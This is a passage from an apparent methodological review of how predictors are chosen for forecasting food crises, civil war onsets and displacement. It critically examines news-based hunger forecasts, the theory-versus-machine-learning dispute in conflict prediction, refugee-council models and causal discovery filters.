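One member of the team checked the parser by hand on 50 articles that mentioned a food crisis and found that it identified about 90 percent of the cause-and-effect statements correctly. The check did not test whether the journalists were right about the causes, and Balashankar and colleagues note that extracting causes from text "is distinct from the statistical analysis of cause and effect". A phrase is on the list because somebody wrote that it leads to hunger, or because it resembles such a phrase.

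The list also included phrases that nobody had described as causes, because the team kept phrases from both the cause and the effect in each sentence the parser selected. For example, from a sentence about drought leading to famine and cholera, the team would keep "cholera" as well as "drought".

### The Granger test

The team next turned each phrase into a series of numbers for every district. The value for a month is the number of articles that mention both the phrase and the district, divided by the number that mention the district. It then tested whether each series Granger-causes the IPC phase. For a phrase w, the equation is

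y(d,t) = a₀ + a₁·y(d,t−3) + … + aₚ·y(d,t−3p) + b₁·x(w,d,t−3) + … + bₖ·x(w,d,t−k−2)

Here y(d,t) is the phase of district d in the quarter ending in month t, and x(w,d,t) is the share of the district's articles that mention phrase w in month t. The forecast for the quarter ending in September therefore uses phases and news from June and earlier. A standard criterion that weighs fit against the number of terms sets p, the number of past phases, and k, the number of months of news.

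If a phrase doesn't help the forecast, all the weights b₁ to bₖ are zero. An F-test compares the squared error of the equation with and without the news terms, and a phrase passes if chance alone would produce so large an improvement less than 1 percent of the time. Of the 1,949 phrases, 167 passed. For 15 phrases, including "price rise", "locusts" and "coup", the team used the change from one period to the next, because the test requires a series that doesn't drift over time.

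A phrase can pass this test and still be almost useless for forecasting. The team fitted the equation to 4,648 rows, one for each of 1,162 districts in each of four quarters. With that many independent rows and a single news term, a phrase passes if it reduces the squared error by about 0.14 percent.

Some phrases will also pass by luck. If all 1,949 were useless, about 19 would still pass a test at the 1 percent level, equal to one in nine of the 167 that did. The true number of lucky phrases may be higher, because rows from districts in the same drought aren't independent. If the 4,648 rows held only as much information as about 2,070 independent ones, a useless phrase would pass 8.6 percent of the time, which is the share that passed. Modest correlation between neighbouring districts could therefore produce a list this long from phrases with no predictive value.

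That is unlikely, because the share of phrases that passed fell steadily as the team tested phrases further in meaning from the original list. The share was negligible beyond the distance at which the team had stopped expanding the list. Useless phrases should pass at about the same rate whatever they mean, so the low rate among distant phrases suggests that few phrases passed by luck. This inference would not hold if the distant phrases were too rare in local news to pass.

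The 2021 version allows a rough comparison of the parser with the expansion step. Of the 167 phrases that passed, 101 came from the parser's 1,211, which leaves 66 from the 738 added later, for pass rates of 8.3 and 8.9 percent. The added phrases only resembled the parser's finds but did as well, although they had an advantage because the team looked for them around phrases that had already passed. Meaning seems to help in finding predictive phrases, but there is no sign here that the cause-and-effect grammar helps further.

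The team ran the Granger test only on data from July 2009 to July 2010 and scored its forecasts only on later periods. This avoids the leak that occurs when analysts choose predictors on the whole table and cross-validate afterwards. In the 2021 version, however, Balashankar and colleagues described a somewhat different equation and no such time limit, yet also arrived at 167 phrases in the same 12 groups. Two different tests would rarely agree so closely, and if the original selection used all the years, the scores overstate the forecasts' accuracy. The replication package, *food_crisis_predictions_nlp*, includes the code for the test and the processed data series but not the news articles, so other researchers can check part of this.

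### The forecasts

The team compared four forecasts of a district's phase three months ahead, using 40,952 quarterly rows from the 1,162 districts in 21 countries. One was the projection by FEWS NET's analysts, and the other three came from random forests. The first forest used traditional predictors, namely nine measures of conflict, food prices, rainfall, evaporation and vegetation, along with five fixed facts such as population and terrain. The second used the 167 news phrases, and the third used both sets. All three also used the district's phases over the previous six quarters.

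The team trained each forest on earlier periods, tuned it on a validation period, and tested it on later ones. In the last two columns below, an outbreak is a rise to phase 3 or higher that lasts at least two periods, in a district that was previously at phase 2 or lower. The test periods had 1,852 outbreaks. The team set the forests' alarms so that 80 percent of them were correct, compared with 71 percent of the experts' alarms.

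| Forecast | Error (RMSE) | Outbreaks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEWS NET experts | 0.1892 | about 940 | about 390 |
| Traditional predictors | 0.1486 | 1,145 | about 290 |
| News | 0.0989 | 1,432 | about 360 |
| Traditional predictors and news | 0.0819 | 1,677 | about 420 |

The model using only news had about a third less error than the traditional model, and the model combining both had 45 percent less. Of the 48 outbreaks that reached phase 4 or 5, the traditional model predicted 26, the news model 33 and the combined model 43. Adding news also improved the traditional model's forecasts up to 12 months ahead. Adding the experts' projections to any of the forests made no significant difference.

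The comparison has no persistence baseline. If the errors are in phases, such a baseline would have an error of at least roughly 0.2 from the outbreaks alone, because it misses each of them by a phase or more. That error is larger than those of all four forecasts in the table. The traditional model also already used the recent phases, so the news model's advantage does not come from a weak baseline, as such advantages can in conflict forecasting.

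The improvement from news data also doesn't depend on the random forest. The 2021 version used a linear model on the 15 countries with the most crises, and adding news cut its error by 34 percent, nearly the same as in the forest.

### How much the selection contributed

Replacing rainfall and price data with news changes the model's information, so the table cannot show whether choosing phrases by cause was a good way to use the news. The team gave the forest each of the 167 phrases at three levels (district, province and country) for six separate months, which makes 3,006 news inputs. There were 167 traditional inputs, which matches the number of phrases only by coincidence. The news model had the smaller error with 18 times as many inputs, so the gain did not come from a shorter list.

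Many of those 3,006 inputs are similar to each other. The series for phrases in the same group have an average correlation of 0.70, and a phrase's count in May resembles its count in June, so the model has far fewer than 3,006 distinct patterns to fit. But the data also contain far fewer than 40,952 independent cases. If all the districts of a country moved together, the data would amount to about 740 country-quarters, many of them from the same long crisis. The forest still had several times that many inputs after all the filtering, and only the averaging of trees and the tuning protected it from fitting chance patterns.

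The right way to test the selection is to remove it and measure the change in error. Balashankar and colleagues did this in their supplement and report that every step was necessary for the large reductions in error. The main text gives no error figures for these tests. Dropping a step changes how many phrases the model has as well as which ones, so either change could explain a larger error. Without the Granger test, 1,949 phrases would remain and the forest would have about 35,000 news inputs. Without the expansion, the list would be shorter than 167. A comparison with 167 phrases chosen another way, such as the most frequent ones in local news, would separate the effect of the choice of phrases from the effect of their number.

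The 2021 version includes one alternative to selection, the lasso, which drops weak predictors by itself. Balashankar and colleagues applied it after their own selection, and it increased the error by 9.9 percent for the traditional model, 1.4 percent for the news model and 4.4 percent for the combined one. The 9.9 percent increase, in the model with the fewest inputs, more likely means that the penalty was too large than that there was little overfitting left to remove. A lasso with a very small penalty is almost the same as ordinary regression, so a well-chosen penalty should rarely do much worse.

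The team found that each additional year of training data cut the error by 6 to 8 percent in every model, so the forests were still short of data even with tens of thousands of rows. Although the team chose its phrases using a single year of data, they remained useful for almost a decade, through droughts, wars and a pest outbreak that had not yet happened when the phrases were chosen. This supports the claim that predictors chosen by meaning have a stable relation with the outcome. However, the team retrained the forest as it moved forward in time, so the way the model used the fixed list of phrases changed.

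### Symptoms on a list of causes

Nine of the 12 groups of phrases concern recognised causes of hunger, such as conflict, weather, pests and economic problems, and they account for 92 percent of the articles that mention any phrase on the list. The other three groups cover food crises, humanitarian aid, and negative words with no particular link to hunger. The list includes phrases that describe responses to hunger, such as "call for donations", or conditions that often accompany it, such as "cholera outbreak". Strict causal selection would remove such phrases. Machefer and colleagues likewise treat measures of food stress as symptoms when they estimate causes.

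Symptoms can still improve a forecast, so they can pass a Granger test. But a model that uses them may be picking up reports of crises that have already begun instead of forecasting new ones. In the 2021 version, the team recomputed all the news series without any article that contained one of its 13 seed phrases, such as "famine". The reduction in error compared with the traditional model fell only slightly, from 34.1 to 33.8 percent for news alone and from 40 to 39.1 percent for news and traditional predictors together. So the model does not depend on articles that openly discuss hunger. However, the filter would keep articles about aid convoys and appeals if they used none of the 13 phrases.

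News reports can also repeat the official classification. Ulimwengu (2026), in *Large Language Models as Measurement Instruments in Applied Economics*, calls this benchmark leakage. He used a language model to score the severity of the food situations described in 206 public documents, and notes that if a document already mentions IPC phase 4, a high score does not test the method independently. The news-based forecasts use articles published at least three months before the outcome, so the articles cannot contain it. But they can contain the previous phase, which the model already has, or FEWS NET's projection of the next one. Using a projection is legitimate because it is public when the forecast is made, but part of the news model's skill would then come from the experts it outperforms.

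Relying on news also exposes a forecast to changes in the news business, much as Google's flu estimates depended on how people searched. The team simulated such changes by removing sources. Dropping the largest, which supplied 18.4 percent of the articles, raised the combined model's error from 0.0819 to 0.0953. Dropping the ten largest, which supplied 38.4 percent, raised it to 0.1137, still well below the traditional model's 0.1486. Forecasts were also more accurate where newspapers covered a region more closely. Because the simulation removed sources from the whole period, it doesn't cover a government that starts to censor reports of hunger after the model has been trained. In that case, a drop in reports would look like a drop in hunger.

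### How the alarms were set

The number of outbreaks each model catches depends on two cutoffs that turn its forecasts into alarms. A model raises an alarm for a quarter if its forecasts for that quarter and the next are both at or above the upper cutoff and its forecast for the previous quarter is at or below the lower one. For each model, the team tried values from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.001 for both cutoffs, about 16 million pairs, and reported the number of outbreaks caught by the pair that gave 80 percent precision. The combined model's lower cutoff was 2.105 and its upper cutoff was 3.314.

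The methods section describes no separate data for this search, and the precision of 80 percent refers to the outbreaks in the test periods, so the team apparently set the cutoffs on the same outbreaks it counted. Two numbers fitted to 1,852 outbreaks cannot overfit much, and each model had the same advantage, so the differences between models are probably about right. But an agency has to set its cutoffs before it knows the outcomes, so its precision would not be exactly 80 percent. All six cutoffs in the 2023 article also round to the values in the 2021 version, which is surprising because the two versions used different types of model and different sets of countries.

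The timing of the alarms matters more. An alarm for the quarter ending in September needs the forecast for December, and a three-month forecast for December uses the phase observed in September. If the team used its three-month forecasts throughout, as the formula implies, each alarm depends partly on whether the crisis has already begun. To warn in June of a crisis in September, an agency would need a six-month forecast for December, which would be less accurate. This does not affect the errors in the table, but the numbers of outbreaks caught are probably too high for every model and cannot be read as three-month warnings.

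Balashankar and colleagues also describe three crises in which early signs appeared in the news. In one, in Yambio county, South Sudan, mentions of pests peaked in September 2016, as the fall armyworm spread through Africa. This was four months before satellite images showed the damage to vegetation and five months before the county moved from phase 2 to phase 3. The combined model forecast the change, but not when the team removed the phrases about pests. In another, in the Somali district of Jamaame, reports of violence increased five months before the district reached phase 4 in July 2011, while the conflict database recorded no deaths there until the summer of 2012.

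The third case, a drought in Ethiopia's Majang district, is weaker evidence. The district moved from phase 1 to phase 3 in July 2010, the last month of the data the team used to choose its phrases. The drought phrases were therefore on the list partly because of what happened that year, so the model's success in Majang is a poor guide to how it would do in a new drought.

### News models without a causal filter

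Other researchers have forecast hunger from news without using expert assumptions about its causes. *Unsupervised news analysis for enhanced high-frequency food insecurity assessment* (2024) describes one such system for Somalia. It uses a topic model, which, without any information about hunger, finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same articles, such as words about rain and harvests or about fighting and checkpoints. The forecaster can then use each topic's share of the news as a predictor. The system's forecasts were competitive even without standard indicators such as food prices.

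Topic modelling shortens the list of predictors without using the outcomes, so it guards against chance correlations more strictly than the Granger test, which selects predictors by their relationship to the outcomes. But the topics that take up most of the news may have nothing to do with hunger. A test in one country, with few separate crises, cannot establish whether the advantage outweighs this weakness.

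Ahn, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *HungerGist*, went further and trained a neural network on the articles themselves. They collected 53,266 articles about nine African countries from 2017 to 2020 and used a pretrained language model to turn the sentences into numbers. The network learned which passages to weigh most heavily when forecasting each country's average phase a month ahead. They also trained it to forecast food prices and social unrest, on the theory that these share causes with hunger and would give the network more to learn from.

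Nine countries over 44 months give 396 outcomes, which is very few for a network of this kind. To get more training samples, Ahn and colleagues drew ten random sets of sentences from each country's articles for each month, producing 3,960 samples. This gives the network more varied text, but it adds no crises, because the ten samples for each country and month share one outcome.

On data from 2020, the network's error was 0.790 phases, compared with 1.074 for a baseline that combined keywords, traditional predictors and past phases. The network did better in seven of the nine countries and worse in Niger and Burkina Faso. The baseline was modelled on the 2021 version of the news-based system, but Ahn and colleagues rebuilt it for monthly forecasts of whole countries and used a fixed list of keywords from experts, without the parser or the larger set of districts. The result therefore doesn't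 show how the 2023 system would have done, which limits it as evidence against choosing words by cause.

Both errors are also large for forecasts one month ahead. Ahn and colleagues obtained monthly values by drawing a straight line between quarterly phases, so when a country moves up a phase over a quarter, its monthly value changes by only a third of a phase. Repeating the last value would probably have given a much smaller error than either model. With only 234 country-months of training data, the baseline may have overfitted, in which case beating it would not be much of an achievement.

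### From the study to a live service

After the 2023 article, Fraiberger, who works at the World Bank, announced in the Bank's *Predicting food crisis outbreaks using natural language processing of news streams* that the team planned to publish regular updates of its indicators and forecasts. On 12 June 2025, Balashankar, Zimmer and colleagues described a larger plan in *Reading between the lines*, on the development-economics site VoxDev. With support from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, they intended to provide weekly updates for districts in all 78 countries that can borrow from the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that lends to the poorest countries. They presented the service as an addition to existing warning systems and suggested linking it to funds such as the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund.

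In the same article, they summarise the research as predicting outbreaks up to 12 months ahead with 46 percent higher accuracy than existing systems. The 46 percent is the increase in outbreaks caught, from 1,145 with the traditional model to 1,677 with the combined one, in three-month forecasts for 21 countries. News also reduced the forecast error up to 12 months ahead, but that is a separate result.

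Forecasting for the 78 countries is also harder than the original task, because at least 41 of them were not among the 37 in the study. The team tested its models only on countries in the training data, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models would work in new ones. The closest thing to a test on new countries is the result for 16 countries with no data on the traditional predictors, where the news model still did better than the FEWS NET experts.

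Little is known publicly about how the live forecasts perform. Slides for a talk by the team, *Leveraging News Data for AI-powered Food Insecurity Forecasts* (Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger), include a World Bank interface labelled as a demonstration with dummy data. *AI and Global Food Security*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, after a meeting of experts in December 2025, describes a World Bank project called ZeroHungerAI, which uses large language models to turn local news into frequent indicators of hunger. It does not mention the 2023 study in connection with the project and gives no figures on accuracy. *The role of language technology and artificial intelligence in food security policymaking* (2026), a review of studies that apply language technology to food policy, concludes that limited deployment keeps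 such tools from having much effect. The Food Security Portal's summary of the review says it covers 60 studies, most of them at an early stage.

Checking live forecasts has also become harder, because the classifications used to check them now rest on less data. The closure of the US aid agency USAID in early 2025 heavily disrupted FEWS NET, according to CSIS. The World Food Programme interviewed 800,000 households in 2025, down from 1.1 million in 2024, and in March 2026 only two of 18 countries in West and Central Africa could support the region's classification round with newly collected data, the World Bank reports. If analysts fill these gaps with news reports, they will classify districts partly from the same articles the model uses, so forecasts and classifications would agree more often even if both were wrong.

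## Choosing predictors by theory and expert judgement: war and displacement

Forecasters can also choose predictors from academic theory, such as political scientists' work on how disputes between governments and their opponents turn into war. Blair and Sambanis (2020), in *Forecasting Civil Wars*, tested whether predictors chosen this way forecast better than those chosen by procedures that ignore theory, and reported that they do. Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, reanalysed the forecasts and concluded the opposite. Blair and Sambanis (2021), in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?*, defended their result.

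### Theories of escalation against event counts

Blair and Sambanis used event data, which are records of who did what to whom that software extracts from news reports. Their escalation model used a short list of predictors from theories of how conflicts escalate. These describe what governments and their opponents do from month to month. Earlier forecasts of civil war had relied mostly on features of a country that change slowly, such as its income or terrain.

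Blair and Sambanis compared the escalation model with four models that had no theory of escalation behind them, called quad, Goldstein, CAMEO and average. The quad model is named after a common way of sorting events into four classes: verbal cooperation, material cooperation, verbal conflict and material conflict. The Goldstein model is named after a scale that scores events from −10 (most hostile) to +10 (most cooperative). CAMEO is a detailed codebook of political events, which one large news database uses to sort events into 316 categories. Blair and Sambanis also compared the escalation model with models based on countries' structural features.

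Kapoor and Narayanan count 15,744 rows in the test data, which cover the years after 2007. That matches 164 countries over the 96 months from 2008 to 2015. Only 11 of these rows, about one in 1,400, are onsets of civil war. Blair and Sambanis reported areas under the ROC curve of 0.82 for forecasts one month ahead and 0.85 for forecasts six months ahead, and up to 0.92 for other versions of the model. They concluded that the escalation model consistently beat its rivals.

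Even a model with a very good ROC area would give an agency many false alarms when onsets are this rare. If a model placed all 11 onsets among the riskiest tenth of the rows, its ROC area would be at least 0.9. But an agency that acted on that tenth would respond to 1,574 alarms, more than 99 percent of them false.

### How smoothing the curve changes the score

As a forecaster lowers the cutoff for raising an alarm, the ROC curve rises by one eleventh each time the cutoff passes one of the 11 onsets, and moves slightly to the right each time it passes a calm row. The resulting staircase, called the empirical curve, has at most 11 steps up. The area under it is the share of onset and calm pairs in which the onset has the higher score.

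Blair and Sambanis replaced the staircase-shaped ROC curve with a smooth one. Their smoothing method assumes that the forecasts for onsets and for calm rows each follow a bell curve once put on a suitable scale, and draws the ROC curve those two bell curves would produce. The smooth and staircase versions are usually close when there are many onsets, but with 11 they can rank models differently, as in this invented example.

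| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Where the 11 onsets rank | Six above 99% of calm rows, five above 40% | All above 74% of calm rows |
| Area under the empirical curve | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Area under a smoothed curve | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Model B has the larger area under the staircase ROC curve. Model A ranks six of the onsets 25 percentage points higher than model B does, and the other five 34 points lower. Smoothing with a bell curve stretches the top of the scale, so moving from 74 to 99 percent counts as 1.7 standard deviations, while moving from 74 to 40 counts as only 0.9. The six easy onsets therefore raise model A's smoothed score by more than the five missed ones lower it. Other smoothing methods would give somewhat different figures.

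Smoothing is reasonable if the bell curves fit, because it removes some of the accidental jumps in the staircase, but 11 onsets are too few to check the fit. The empirical area doesn't depend on that assumption, and according to Beger and colleagues it is the usual choice in conflict forecasting. When they used empirical curves and corrected the other mistakes they had found, several of the rival models beat the escalation model.

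Among those other mistakes, Blair and Sambanis had set up two structural models incorrectly. They had also registered a list of the 30 countries most at risk of a new civil war in the first half of 2016, but then checked their forecasts for those months against ongoing wars instead of new ones. Under that rule, naming a country already at war can count as correctly forecasting an onset, although it takes no skill.

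Blair and Sambanis replied that these criticisms were "misguided or inconsequential" and that the whole dispute depended on the choice of curve, which they considered subjective. They extended their analysis and reported that the escalation model matched or outperformed the less theoretical models on a range of other measures.

### What 11 onsets can decide

The test data are too small to show whether the escalation model predicts better than its rivals. Kapoor and Narayanan, who looked for leaks in war forecasts and found none in this study, computed the uncertainty of the smoothed scores, the version that favours the escalation model. In the table below, each range is a 95 percent confidence interval for the ROC area. Each p-value is the probability that the escalation model would lead by at least as much as it did if it were no better than the rival.

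| Model | One month ahead | p-value | Six months ahead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 0.66–0.95 | | 0.64–0.93 | |
| Quad | 0.63–0.95 | 0.26 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.34 |
| Goldstein | 0.62–0.93 | 0.14 | 0.68–0.93 | 0.47 |
| CAMEO | 0.65–0.95 | 0.34 | 0.58–0.92 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.65–0.95 | 0.25 | 0.60–0.92 | 0.25 |

Every interval lies above 0.5, so each model probably ranks onsets better than guessing would. None of the p-values is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The sources disagree on which reported score belongs to which horizon, though the difference hardly matters with intervals this wide. Beger and colleagues quote the original article as giving 0.82 for one month and 0.85 for six, while Kapoor and Narayanan give 0.85 for the one-month model.

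A single onset can change the models' ranking. If a model's forecast for one of the 11 onsets exceeds those for 50 percent of the calm rows instead of 95 percent, its empirical area falls by 0.04, which is more than the escalation model's 0.03 lead over the CAMEO model at one month. A 0.03 lead would need about 170 onsets to reach the test's 0.05 threshold, and at the 2008 to 2015 rate that many would take more than a century to occur.

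Beger and colleagues think it would be more useful to test theories through forecasts than to set theory against machine learning.

### Theory and the record of past violence

Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, tried such a test on communal violence in West Africa, such as clashes between farmers and herders in Nigeria. The two main explanations for this violence focus on competition for land and water, which drought can worsen, and on governance, including whether local institutions settle disputes.

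They trained random forests on data from 2012 to 2019 and forecast whether communal violence would occur in each square of about 55 by 55 kilometres in each quarter of 2020. Every model included population density and night-time lights, a rough measure of local wealth. They added environmental predictors, such as rainfall, soil moisture and vegetation, or governance predictors, such as surveyed trust in traditional leaders and the square's remoteness. Some versions also included past conflict in and around the square.

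Both groups of predictors improved the area under the precision-recall curve when the model left out the conflict record, and the environmental group helped more. Adding either group made no real difference once the model included that record. Scores often varied more between repeated runs of the same model than between models with different predictors. Mittermaier and Gottwick conclude that theories appear to improve forecasts only when the comparison model is artificially weak, because past violence already reflects the effects of environment and governance.

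This is strong evidence against expecting theory to improve short-term forecasts of ongoing violence. It is weaker evidence about new violence because, as Mittermaier and Gottwick point out, a place with no past conflict has no record to learn from. A score over all squares depends mostly on places where violence keeps recurring, so a gain in forecasting new outbreaks could easily go unnoticed.

Mittermaier and Gottwick prefer to connect theory and forecasts by examining the full model. They used SHAP, a method from game theory that divides each forecast into contributions from the individual predictors. Governance contributed much more than the environment, the reverse of their order in the accuracy test without the conflict record. Both results can be right, because SHAP measures how much a model uses a predictor, and a model can rely on a predictor that it could replace with another without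 losing accuracy.

### Displacement indicators from interviews and experts

The Danish Refugee Council chooses predictors based on what displaced people and specialists say causes people to flee. Nair, Madsen and Kjærum (2023), in *An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment*, describe how the charity built its Foresight model with IBM. The team started from interviews with thousands of people on the move and grouped the reasons they gave, such as conflict, economic need, and a lack of rights and services. It then looked for published indicators to represent each group.

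This method has two weaknesses as a way of finding causes. The interviews cover only people who left, so they cannot show whether those who stayed faced the same conditions. Some reasons for leaving also have no matching indicator. For example, people often told interviewers that they left because others were leaving, which no national statistic records.

The method also does not produce a short list of predictors. The team had over 120 indicators in 2023, and the number has grown since. Foresight therefore relies on other protections against overfitting. It averages the forecasts of gradient-boosted trees and linear models, and it forecasts each country's total number of displaced people one to three years ahead.

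Kjærum and Madsen (2025), in *Pushing the boundaries of anticipatory action using machine learning*, compared 214 of these forecasts, covering 26 countries, with the official figures. The forecasts were off by 19 percent on average, with a median error of 11 percent. Humanitarian agencies also write joint aid plans each year, and 123 of these plans had a matching Foresight forecast. The plans' figures were off by 23 percent on average (median 17 percent), and Foresight's by 19 percent (median 12 percent).

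Aid plans are a weak benchmark, because agencies draw them up in different ways and some include no real forecast. The persistence baseline is harder to beat, and Nair and colleagues found it very competitive in countries with long-running displacement, such as Afghanistan. They chose boosted trees because they did best overall, but they do not report the baseline's scores.

Foresight also has trouble predicting sudden crises, and would have missed the flight of close to a million Rohingya from Myanmar in 2017. Expert judgement did little better in that case. Three weeks before the exodus, UNHCR rated the risk of an emergency in neighbouring Bangladesh as medium.

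The charity's second model, AHEAD, forecasts displacement in districts and provinces three to four months ahead. The team chose the predictors with experts on displacement and the local context. The predictors include conflict, food insecurity, the state of vegetation and the share of people who are underweight. The model assumes that they relate to displacement in the same way everywhere and at all times, which amounts to full pooling.

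Kjærum and Madsen tested AHEAD on Burkina Faso at seven past dates, each time training it only on earlier data and forecasting displacement four months ahead in each of 45 provinces. Its average error was 15 percent, compared with 21 percent for both a persistence baseline, which forecasts no change, and a forecast that continued each province's trend over the previous 24 months. The persistence baseline may have been unusually hard to beat, because displacement records often repeat an old figure when nobody has taken a new measurement, and a forecast of no change is exactly right for those months.

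The 315 forecasts come from seven moments in one country's conflict, so they carry much less information than 315 independent forecasts would. The model was also least accurate where an early warning matters most. Its average error rose to 34 percent in the quarter of cases with the largest relative changes.

AHEAD's record as a trigger for aid is harder to judge. An agency that acted whenever the model forecast at least 10,000 newly displaced people would act 12 percent of the time and make the right choice 90 percent of the time. But those figures would fit if large increases occurred in anywhere from 2 to 22 percent of cases, so an agency that never acted could have been right between 78 and 98 percent of the time.

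Kjærum and Madsen also looked for warning signs in interviews from the Sahel, where monitors ask people about their safety. When 40 percent or fewer of respondents felt free to move around in and outside their community, the next month was more likely to be violent. An alarm based on this rule, meant to predict months in the most violent quarter of the data, was right in 81 percent of cases, but never raising the alarm would have been right in 75 percent.

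In Akobo, South Sudan, the charity brings in local judgement after the model has made its forecast, instead of building it into the model. A forecast of 1,000 more displaced people triggers needs assessments, which are cheap. Talks between the communities, and later the storing of relief goods near the likely destinations, begin only when signs appear that local peace committees named in advance, such as cattle raids on the edge of town and young men disappearing from the markets. This keeps expert knowledge out of the training data, where a few episodes could distort it, but nobody has yet measured whether the combination gives better warnings.

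### The experts' causal network

IBM and the Danish Refugee Council also built a model in which experts supplied the causal structure. *Machine learning in action for the humanitarian sector*, an account IBM published in 2019, describes a workshop in Ireland where specialists drew the links they expected between groups of indicators, such as governance, the economy and conflict. IBM called the resulting drawing a "spaghetti" network. Nair and colleagues explain how the team turned expert drawings like this into a model:

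1. The experts drew a generous network that contained every influence they thought likely.
2. The team removed feedback loops by deleting the weakest links, because the method cannot handle them. Conflict can damage an economy and a damaged economy can feed conflict, but the network can keep only one of the two links.
3. The team sorted each indicator, and displacement itself, into a few levels, such as low, medium and high.
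4. An algorithm used the data to decide which of the remaining links to keep, and estimated how likely each level of an indicator is for every combination of levels of its parents.

The probability of any complete set of conditions is then the product of the estimated probabilities of each indicator's value given the values of its parents. An analyst can fix some values, such as severe conflict and a weak economy, and calculate the probability of each level of displacement.

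The experts' drawing limits overfitting because it rules out many links before the algorithm runs. Suppose there are 500 rows, one for each country in each year, and every indicator has three levels. If displacement has two parents, their levels can combine in 9 ways, with about 55 rows for each combination. With five parents, there are 243 combinations and about two rows for each, so the estimated probabilities would be mostly noise.

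According to *Machine learning in action for the humanitarian sector*, such networks usually forecast less well than purely data-driven models. The team therefore used boosted trees for its forecasts and the network for exploring scenarios. The paper's claim is one of the few direct statements comparing expert and data-driven choices in displacement forecasting, but the paper gives no scores for it. The experts' choices may not be the reason for the weaker forecasts, because building the networks also involves sorting numbers into levels and deleting feedback loops, which both discard information.

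The data-driven model also had trouble with scenarios. When the team changed an input, such as the level of conflict, the boosted trees gave unreliable answers because the training data were sparse. The team used simple linear estimates for scenarios instead. An early version of the system forecast that Ethiopian migration to Saudi Arabia would rise by 8 percent if employment in Ethiopia improved sharply, and by 4 percent if unemployment rose to the worst levels in the region. Both forecasts could be right, because wages can pay for travel and unemployment is a reason to leave. But a flexible model trained on few cases can also produce such a pattern by chance.

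### Letting the data choose

Researchers have also used data to choose predictors of displacement. Qi and colleagues, whose forecasts of Somali asylum applications illustrated how much the choice of penalty matters, used an elastic net to select from candidates that covered familiar causes of flight. These included rainfall and soil moisture in each district, news-based measures of conflict, politics and the economy, and the share of asylum applications that each European country accepts. The candidates came from existing knowledge about migration, and the penalty only determined which of them to keep.

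They screened the candidate predictors before applying the penalty. For each one, they searched for the delay at which it best matched later asylum applications, and kept it if the match was statistically significant and changes in the predictor came before changes in applications. Searching over many delays gives a useless predictor many chances to pass. Their procedure also puts the screening before the split into training and test months. If they screened on the whole series, the test months helped to choose the predictors.

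The stricter tuning rule improved point forecasts by 40 percent and forecast ranges by 79 percent. The score for ranges rewards narrow ones and penalizes outcomes that fall outside them. Both tuning rules used the same screened candidates, so a leak in the screening would probably have affected both. The comparison shows the value of a stricter penalty, but it includes no list of predictors chosen by theory. The number of months is uncertain because the article's stated total is 48, but its dates span 60.

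*Proximal Iteration for Nonlinear Adaptive Lasso* (2024) uses a penalty to select variables in a model of migration between countries, which has about 200,000 possible parameters. The procedure kept four variables: whether two countries share a border, whether they have colonial ties, how many people died in conflict in the country of origin, and the distance between the capitals. The four-variable model forecast better than both the full model and a model with no predictors.

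A migration specialist would probably have named the same four predictors, so here a search through the data produced something close to a theory-based list. But the full model was easy to beat, and a fairer comparison would have been with a short list that a specialist wrote beforehand.

Henningsen kept all 95 predictors in the UNHCR model but combined them using principal component analysis, which turns correlated predictors into a few new ones, each a weighted sum of all the originals. Five of the new predictors captured about 90 percent of the variation in the original 95, and models that used these five consistently beat models that used all 95. Like topic modelling, the method does not use the outcome, which guards against chance matches.

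She did directly test the idea that people tend to flee from violence that is happening or about to happen. She gave the model a forecast of conflict for the target month instead of the latest conflict data. This consistently improved the results, although it also introduced the conflict forecast's errors. Her overall benchmark was a forecast that always chose the most common class, which is much easier to beat than a persistence forecast when large refugee flows continue for years.

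### No comparison on equal terms

As with the news phrases, a fair test compares two lists of the same length, using the same type of model and tuning for both. The data-chosen list must be drawn only from the training periods, and there must be enough separate episodes to detect a difference in accuracy between the lists. None of these studies meets all these conditions.

| Forecast | What the researchers compared | What prevents a fair comparison |
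|---|---|---|
| Civil war onset | Escalation predictors with other summaries of events | Different kinds and numbers of predictors, and only 11 test onsets |
| Communal violence in West Africa | Models with and without each theory's predictors | No predictors chosen by data |
| Displacement in Burkina Faso | An expert-chosen list with two simple baselines | No rival list |
| Displacement network by IBM | An expert-drawn network with data-driven models | Different types of model and no published scores |
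| Somali asylum applications | Two ways of setting a penalty | No list chosen by theory |
| Flight across borders (UNHCR) | Five combined predictors with all 95 | No list chosen by theory |

Burkina Faso would be the easiest place to start, because Kjærum and Madsen have published their data and code. Another team could rerun the 315 forecasts with the same number of predictors, using a penalty to choose them from the earlier data at each of the seven dates. Seven dates in one conflict would not settle the question, but the team could repeat the test in Mali and Niger, which AHEAD also covers.

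## Choosing predictors with causal discovery algorithms

Analysts can also use causal discovery algorithms, which infer from data which variables cause which, without a theory or a panel of experts. A well-known example is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. To filter predictors, it starts with every candidate, tests whether each one still relates to the outcome when others are held fixed, and drops those that do not.

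### Holding drought fixed

Suppose drought drives displacement and also lowers livestock prices, because herders rush to sell, but prices have no effect on displacement. If the severity of drought across districts has a correlation of 0.8 with the fall in prices and 0.7 with displacement, then the fall in prices and displacement have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. An analyst who ranks predictors by correlation would therefore keep both drought and prices.

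The partial correlation measures how closely two variables are related after subtracting what a third accounts for. For a predictor x, an outcome y and a third variable z, it is

r(xy given z) = (r(xy) − r(xz)·r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

The numerator of the partial correlation between prices and displacement given drought is 0.56 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0. Among districts with equally severe drought, a larger fall in prices is not associated with more displacement, so the algorithm drops prices. It keeps drought because the partial correlation between drought and displacement given prices is 0.51.

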